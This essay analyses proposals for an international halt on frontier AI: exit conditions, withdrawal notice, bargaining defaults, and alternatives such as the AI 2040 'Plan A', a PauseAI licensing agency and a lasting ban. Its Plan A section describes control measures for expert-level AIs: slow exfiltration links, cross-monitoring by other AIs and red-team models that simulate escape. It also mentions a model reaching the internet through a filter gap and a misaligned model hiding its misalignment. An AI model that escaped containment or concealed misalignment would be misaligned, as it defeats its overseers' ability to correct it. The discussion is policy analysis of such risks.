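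Finke suggests that a country outside the agreement might create such a change by nearly overtaking the members. But the convention covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and Finke himself foresees this one. Other governments could cite the negotiating records as evidence that everybody had known about the possibility. A single government could therefore block the end of the halt indefinitely, and a government determined to resume development would probably have to break the agreement.

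A fixed term is easy to verify but also easy to prepare for. A developer that expected the halt to lapse could buy chips and plan to start its next training run the day after it ended. Lobbyists would also know exactly when to pressure governments voting on an extension.

A right to withdraw after extraordinary events leaves each country to decide which events are extraordinary. A government that simply wanted to race could claim that a rival was hiding a data centre. Finke nevertheless includes this right in case a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre to house those chips. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one developer has finished a frontier data centre in about four. He recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal, so that members could respond in time.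 That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in 2010.

A short notice period helps a country that has to react to an outsider, but it gives the remaining members less warning. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. MIRI presents this orderly exit as one way to avoid military conflict. Finke's proposal doesn't require a departing country to give up its chips, so it could keep its data centres. MIRI's rule is safer if the country obeys it, but a government that has decided to race is unlikely to spend a year dismantling the equipment it needs.

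### Exits that depend on evidence

Governments could appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with the halt and without it. If ending the halt would barely change the risk, they could end it. (Finke's text states this test the wrong way round, evidently by mistake.) Suppose the council puts the risk at 4% with the halt and 20% without it. The halt is then greatly reducing the risk and should continue. If secret projects later raise the first figure to 18%, the halt is reducing the risk only slightly and governments could end it, even though AI is as dangerous as before.

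This test would not preserve a halt that had stopped working. However, it rewards cheating, since a government that ran a secret project would raise the risk under the agreement and so help to end it. Governments could also influence the result less drastically, by appointing experts who already held the desired opinion. They could also disagree honestly with the council, for example about how to weigh mass unemployment against extinction, and some might refuse to sign if its verdict were binding.

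A narrower question would leave the experts less room for judgement. Finke suggests a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, that would allow the halt to end once they were solved. One candidate is building an AI system with provable guarantees, by extracting the algorithms that a neural network has learned and proving mathematically that they meet a safety requirement. Many developers consider this impossible, so a government that wanted a permanent ban could propose it as a reasonable-sounding exit condition.

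Easier tests can give false reassurance. Finke's example is a set of filters that Anthropic built to block harmful answers. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system with these filters, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. A developer that could choose the testers and the time limit would strongly influence whether its system passed.

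Finke also considers requiring each government to submit plans for dealing with advanced AI, including possible job losses. A government could delay the end of the halt by not submitting its plan, even without bad intent. Countries in the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had done so by September.

Incidents are easier to count. The AI Risk Repository, a database that Finke cites, recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents deliberately, and a company that wanted it lifted could conceal its own. Even without such manipulation, the count would mostly cover systems that the halt still allowed. A year without accidents involving those systems would be weak evidence that more capable ones are safe, so Finke's "medium" rating for accuracy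 seems too high.

### Finke's five-year proposal

A joint global project would put frontier development under one organisation, which would no longer have to race against rival companies. But a government could prevent the halt from ending this way by declining to join, and if the agreement named it an essential member, it could demand major concessions. The project would also need its own rules for deciding when to train a more capable system.

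Finke prefers to leave the exit conditions to a new body. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed countries mainly to research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That speed is encouraging, but the ozone negotiators had postponed the restrictions, so delay helped the chemical industry. An AI agreement would impose the restrictions first and postpone the exit conditions, so until the halt's term ended, delay would help the countries that wanted it to continue.

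Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could agree to extend the halt by two years or end it. At any point, a country could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

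He does not say what happens if the parties can't agree on an extension either, or if they are still divided after seven years. The agreement is meant to end after five years unless they extend it, so the halt would presumably lapse.

### Who can afford to wait

Suppose two countries reach the end of a halt's term. Country A wants to resume training, and country B wants to extend the halt. They could also agree to restart gradually under supervision.

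| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| The halt lapses | 10 | 0 |
| The halt continues | 0 | 10 |
| Gradual restart under supervision | 6 | 6 |

If the halt lapses without an agreement, country A can reject every proposal and wait, which gets it 10 instead of the 6 it would get from a supervised restart. If the halt continues without an agreement, country B can do the same. Neither default leads to the supervised restart, even though both countries would find it acceptable.

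This weakens one part of Finke's proposal. He wants the parties to approve the new organisation's conditions so that these are neither too lax nor too strict. But if the halt lapses when the parties don't approve any conditions, their approval protects only against conditions that are too strict. A can reject strict conditions and lose nothing, whereas B may have to accept very lax ones because the alternative is no halt.

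A's position is weaker if it fears an unrestricted race. If it valued a lapse at 5 instead of 10, it would prefer the supervised restart, and B would no longer have to accept whatever A offered. B would therefore have a strong reason to spend the five years convincing A that racing was dangerous.

The whaling rule favors B. With only two parties, a three-quarters majority requires both, so B could keep the halt for as long as it liked. If China and the 32 NATO members all voted, 25 countries would have to support a change, and nine could block it.

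A requirement for unanimity would be much harder to meet. If each of the 33 countries were 98% likely to consent and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would consent would be only 51%. Requiring unanimity would make an extension unlikely to pass if the halt lapses by default, and would make the halt very hard to lift if it continues by default. Finke suggests the agreement could instead name a smaller group of signatories whose consent would be enough to move to the next phase.

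The whaling rule allows limited changes when enough members support them. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (2014) changed the limits for aboriginal subsistence whaling around Greenland but left the commercial limits at zero. Parties to an AI halt could similarly allow large training runs for medical research while keeping the cap on other large runs.

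The negotiators could also choose a default that neither side liked much. If they failed to agree, the cap might rise by a small amount set in advance. If A and B each valued that outcome at 4, both would do better by agreeing on the supervised restart. The American nuclear test law of 1992 had a somewhat similar default, which allowed up to 15 tests and then none. For AI, it would be hard to choose an increase large enough to satisfy A without frightening B.

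Keeping the cap unchanged also favors one side, because the cap gets looser as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the same cap allows 243 times as much effective training after five years. Unless the default also lowered the cap or restricted research, A would get much of the progress it wanted even though B's halt was formally still in effect.

The best time to settle the default is before the countries know which of them it will favour. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones by the estimate Finke uses, but neither government can be sure which of them will want to resume in five years. So each has some reason to avoid a rule that could give its rival all the bargaining power.

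### Who would certify that AI is safe

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date, but it calls for a review conference every three years. All members may attend, but only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, and it must do so by consensus. If the United States and China remained the council's only members, either could keep the halt in place on its own. Scher and colleagues chose consensus so that the agreement could withstand short-term pressure to weaken it.

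One proposal gives four conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open. Alignment researchers should have spent years successfully solving problems in their field, and there should be a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and proliferation should be in place, along with a cautious AI project under global monitoring. World leaders could add other requirements, such as measures against unemployment or the concentration of power.

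The draft's article on revision doesn't mention these conditions. The draft's technical body would test models trained within the limits and could propose new thresholds, but either founder could veto them. In practice, Washington and Beijing would decide for themselves whether the conditions had been met. They could lift the halt before the conditions were met, or keep it after everyone else thought they had been.

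The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* requires two things before a halt ends: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". It specifies no certifier, test or date. An international scientific panel could assess the consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science. But governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, and under the same rule a government that disliked the new panel's conclusion could delay it.

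The panel would also have to decide whose opinions counted and how much dissent to accept. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task. If that share fell to one in ten respondents, some people would call it a consensus and others would say that far too many experts were still worried. Employees of AI companies and safety researchers could both have a financial interest in the answer.

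Public support is easier to measure, but the result depends on the question asked. The 2023 polls on a pause, for example, would have fallen on opposite sides of a 55% threshold. In a democracy, a referendum or a vote in parliament would carry more authority than a poll. China has no competitive national elections that could serve the same purpose, and the Statement does not say whether every country's public must agree.

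MIRI's draft, by contrast, has no condition about public support, so two governments could lift the halt even if most people objected. Its consensus condition is also narrower than the Statement's. The Statement requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, and a working safety method doesn't guarantee that, because a hurried developer may fail to use it properly. MIRI's draft partly covers this gap by requiring a monitored project.

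### If nobody can show that it is safe

During a halt, scientists could test safety methods only on the systems it allowed. A method that worked on those might fail on a superintelligence, and nobody could test that without building one. A long record of success would give people more reason to trust the method, but it would not prove that the method would work on a superintelligence.

If the evidence never became good enough, the Statement's prohibition would continue. MIRI's halt would too, unless the two founders lifted it anyway. Under Finke's proposal, the cap would presumably stay in place if the parties had approved exit conditions that nobody could meet. If they had approved none, the halt would lapse after five or seven years, even though AI was no safer.

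Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. They want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment will be and leaders could shorten the agreement later. This is a good reason not to let the halt lapse automatically, but it is less persuasive to a government that doubts the danger and would have to give up the benefits of more capable AI for decades.

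The parties also cannot assume that waiting is safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may eventually have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that believed a secret project was close to success might resume development even if its own scientists could not show that their methods would work.

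## What could replace a halt

When governments lift a halt, they have to settle who may train which systems, who decides, and who gets the benefits. Campaigners and researchers have proposed several arrangements, which differ as much over how to use the time a halt provides as over these questions.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The new scenario is a recommendation that describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors think superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, places the scenario about halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty.

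AI dominates the scenario's 2028 election, and the new president can choose among five plans. Under Plan D, the companies keep racing. Under Plan C, the government regulates them only as far as it can without losing America's lead of a few months. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. Plan S stops the creation of new models but lets existing ones keep running. Plan A is a deal with China. In the short versions of Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed all five plans in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

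The deal comes in about 2029. The two governments tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. They also trace the chips already in use and move them to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team expects the first batch to cost less than $10 billion and to add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

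One alternative is to require data centres that train models to publish logs of their activity, including each model's design and training methods, while data centres that serve customers keep users' conversations private. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous practices and hidden biases, and companies that were behind could catch up. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours publication mainly because people could learn which practices are frightening and stop them.

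Under Plan A, each of the two governments regulates its own companies and checks on the other's, with no world regulator. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba continue to train and sell models below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Other countries have little real say, but they join in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth.

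The two governments still have to agree on which training methods are too dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the AI Futures Project's example from 2031, in which the two sides threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to ban a practice if the United States does too. In general, every country bans whatever most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. The essay objects that this gives the stronger countries better information but does not restrain them. This is a weakness because a country that became more powerful during the slowdown could get the rules loosened. MIRI's draft has numerical limits and gives each founder a veto, so neither could loosen the limits alone, though either could block a sensible change.

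### Growth during the slowdown

In the scenario, economic growth is still fast in the 2030s, reaching about 85% a year by 2032–33. The countries then limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power, partly because small differences in growth would upset the balance between them. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase ninefold within ten years. The countries also confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so that nobody can secretly use a medical technology to make a weapon.

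By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a citizens' dividend. It starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The dividend therefore grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy limited to one doubling a year could grow only fourfold. Either the government takes a rapidly increasing share of output or the two figures measure different things. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, found the economic argument weak even if one accepts the technological one, and wondered how far the policy recommendations depended on it.

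### The pause and the restart

In the mid-2030s, both countries stop raising the ceiling once AI matches the best human experts in nearly every profession. The authors chose this level because they think people could control such systems even if the systems were untrustworthy. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model's parameters would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch each model and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Teams of people would constantly test the defences, with help from models that act as if they were trying to escape.

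OpenAI's research model reached the internet in September 2026 through a gap in a filter, which shows that simple mistakes can defeat containment. Plan A predicts that security will improve once companies no longer have to race. This is plausible, but the models would also be far more capable than those of 2026.

The expert-level models spend the pause working on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but he thinks a billion honest AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could plausibly solve it in a few years. In theory, that is 100 billion researcher-years every year, although many of the AIs would have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

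Before relying on this research, people would have to establish that the models doing it were honest. A model that realised it was misaligned might hide the fact until it no longer needed to. Under Plan A, researchers would first get whatever useful work they could from closely watched models and use it to build more trustworthy ones. Those models would then help design systems that people could understand thoroughly, or even prove to be safe.

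In the scenario, people become very certain around 2040 that the AIs are aligned, and governments then give them control of a few critical functions. For example, an AI controls the nuclear weapons and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Human leaders still make everyday policy. The AIs then start an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives the same year. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that this happens quickly only to keep the story moving, and that if the AIs advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

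The handover is the least developed part of the plan. One of the AI Futures Project's authors conceded that it may be very difficult to make AIs wise enough for this role, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The gap is serious because people who give AIs control of their weapons might not be able to take that control back.

Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if they did, he thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

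### Is Plan A too fast, too slow or too unlikely?

Some readers who share the authors' fears want a much stricter halt. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance of extinction, or of people losing control of the future, at 98% if the leading laboratories continued much as they have. He wanted to dissolve the laboratories and ban both the funding of AI research and the training of new researchers. An author replied that Plan S was a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A", but warned that banning researchers from sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI system was safe.

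Another reader, commenting on TheZvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubted that the pause could work. He argued that millions of AIs at the level of top human experts could not work for years without producing superintelligence, which he expected within a few years of the deal. The plan relies on published logs and foreign auditors to prevent this, so inspectors would have to recognise forbidden research in a huge volume of permitted work. Kokotajlo expects AIs to do work too complex for people to understand if the race continues, and Plan A would have to pause development before that point.

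People who want fast progress have the opposite complaint, that Plan A is too slow. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Alexander expects the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, to protest, but he argues that Plan A's slow world would be richer than the fast one they imagine and might cure cancer by 2035 instead of 2050.

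That answer works only if AI is as powerful as the authors expect. Alexander admits that if AI produces just a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything", but adds that the plan would then hardly matter. He dismisses the possibility too easily, because governments would still have moved the world's AI chips, admitted foreign auditors and delayed useful products to prevent something that was not about to happen.

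Other critics think no government would sign a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that China would want access to American methods and time to catch up. The United States would probably refuse those concessions, but China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as an attempt to contain it.

The authors assume that American leaders will be unusually wise, but they try to give every other country a self-interested reason to cooperate. They think China would accept because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. This explains China's side of the deal better than America's. Kokotajlo argues that America also has a reason to accept, because AI threatens even the country in the lead. An American president might be able to use superintelligence to become a dictator, which would be hard to do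 with nuclear weapons, and the AI could also turn on its makers. Kokotajlo points out that the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated closely during the Second World War while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. But the two countries were fighting the same enemy, and for the comparison to hold, American leaders would have to fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared Germany.

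Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American advances, so slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones too. This would allow Washington to start without a treaty, but China would already have some of what it wanted when talks began.

China might also sign the deal and cheat. The authors put a secret project's chance of victory below 10% in their scenario and conclude that it would not be worth attempting. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog replied that slowing the United States could be enough reward for China even if the project failed. That is reasonable if only the United States slows down, but under Plan A, China's open projects would have to obey the same ceiling, and China could lose every data centre built since the deal if the secret project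 were discovered.

Another reader asked why the government would not take over the AI companies. He argued that politicians would not leave superintelligence in private hands if they believed it was coming, and would have no reason to make a deal with China if they didn't. Plan A opposes giving one president control of the most powerful AI, but this does not make a takeover less likely.

The timetable may be the most immediate problem. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In November his group wrote that an intelligence explosion looked likely in 2027. If either forecast is right, an agreement around 2029 would come too late.

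### A licensing agency

PauseAI's 2024 proposal is much simpler. All UN member states would sign a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Large training runs and model releases would need the agency's approval, and someone would have to oversee each run while it was under way. Developers could release a model only after independent testers had found no dangerous capabilities, and the list of such capabilities could change as AI improved.

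The treaty would not cover narrow AI, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI also wants to ban training on copyrighted material and to make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. These measures would help artists and victims, but the proposal has nothing like Plan A's dividend for people who lose their jobs.

The agency would have more power than the IAEA, on which it is modeled. IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license the reactors. Governments that accept nuclear inspections might still refuse to let an international body decide which AI systems their companies may build. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty postpones this problem by having members adopt the training cap first and then negotiate over an agency to enforce it.

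PauseAI's 2024 proposal calls for strong democratic control but does not set voting rules for the agency. If every country had one vote, governments that represented a small minority of the world's people could approve a system. If votes were weighted by population, China and India would have great influence, and the United States would probably object.

### A single international project

Governments could instead create one organisation to build the most advanced AI for its members. Its laboratories would not have to race one another, and the members could agree in advance how to share the benefits.

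Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, thinks the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence leads towards such a project, even though its signatories want a prohibition. If governments forbid private companies to build superintelligence until it is safe, some official body will probably have to work out how to build it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". He argued that governments already have armies and police, and that a consortium of them would also gain sole control of the most powerful technology ever made.

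His argument is strong against a joint project but weaker against a prohibition that stays in force, because then nobody has to build anything. Plan A raises the same concern about a joint project. It calls for several companies in several countries to reach the same level, so that customers can choose between similar products and no small group chooses the values of every AI. But if more organisations have dangerous systems, there are more places where something could go wrong.

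Governments considered joint control of nuclear technology in 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for a breach. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. A joint AI project would face the same dispute over when the leading country had to hand over what it already had.

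### A lasting ban

The long halt that Scher and colleagues propose and the permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill would both let doctors use a narrow system that reads scans and let companies keep finding new uses for existing models. Kokotajlo thinks that even if all progress stopped now, the next twenty years would bring changes comparable to those of the internet. So a lasting ban would give up future benefits, but the economy would still change.

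Supporters of a halt disagree about how to use the time. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted scientists to raise human intelligence, and to leave most decisions about superintelligence to smarter and wiser people in the future because they would make better ones. An author answered that this would take at least two generations to reach most people. A small group with enhanced intelligence might also build superintelligence faster than anyone else.

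A lasting ban also makes a secret project more rewarding. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would be a tiny fraction of the licensed total, and whatever the project built would have to compete with millions of expert-level AIs. If a ban had kept everyone else at 2026-level AI, the same chips might give their owner a decisive advantage.

| Arrangement | Who may train frontier AI | Who decides | Who benefits | Use of the time gained |
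|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Existing companies, below a shared ceiling | National regulators, after US-Chinese bargaining | Customers everywhere; citizens through a dividend | Expert-level AIs work on alignment |
| PauseAI's agency | Developers with a licence | An international agency | Users of approved systems | Safety research and work on democratic control |
| Single international project | One organisation | Its member governments | Members, on terms they negotiate | Research without competition |
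| Lasting ban | Nobody | Governments that enforce the ban | Users of existing and narrow AI | Disputed among supporters |

### Whether a campaign needs a plan

A campaign could ask for a halt and leave all these choices until later, but governments may refuse to stop until they know what they will get afterwards. Friedman points out that a shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or how countries divide the gains. Campaigners who want to stop first can reply that three nuclear powers suspended their tests in 1958 after arranging little more than a conference. But that halt lasted less than three years, and those powers had no commercial industry to give up.

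A halt with no plan for what follows also lets whoever has the most influence when it ends write the next rules. AI companies would have lawyers and lobbyists ready. A detailed plan offers some protection because the public can see when somebody changes it, but politicians can still take only the parts they like. A government could adopt Plan A's huge growth in computing power and drop the inspections, much as members of Congress kept the word "freeze" and rewrote the rest of the resolution.

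Alexander recalls Kokotajlo describing Plan A as a minimum standard for other proposals. On this view, when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or weaker safety rules, voters should ask where the proposal leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A's. Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours people who already have a plausible plan.

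Someone who thinks the next few training runs might kill everyone can reject that challenge. For them, a halt is worthwhile if it is better than continuing the race, even if it leads to a worse world than Plan A would. The commenter who wanted to dissolve the laboratories took this position. He valued any delay because it gave people more time to find "some miracle", though he could not guess what it would be. The planners answer that secret projects can also use the time and that an agreement may collapse, so people who stop without a plan could waste the safest years of the halt.

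Detailed plans can also divide people who agree on a halt. The author who debated human enhancement had been reluctant to raise the subject because he knew it would provoke people. The AI Futures Project moved its ideas about auctioning galaxies out of the main text of its scenario because it worried about how policymakers in Washington would react. Even so, one user of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, suspected that much of the scenario was too strange to persuade politicians.

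Most people will never read as far as Plan A's stranger details. TheZvi expects them to remember about five points, the first two being to slow down and to make a deal with China. They might also remember that governments would monitor computing power and be able to destroy each other's data centres, and that AI would still advance very quickly. If he is right, the stranger details will do less harm than their critics fear, but the simple version will leave out most of the safeguards.

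PauseAI leaves the details of what follows a pause to policy organisations, which keeps debates about subjects as remote as galaxies out of its protests. It still disagrees with the AI Futures Project about who should license the first large training run after a halt. PauseAI would give the decision to an international agency, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would leave it to national regulators.
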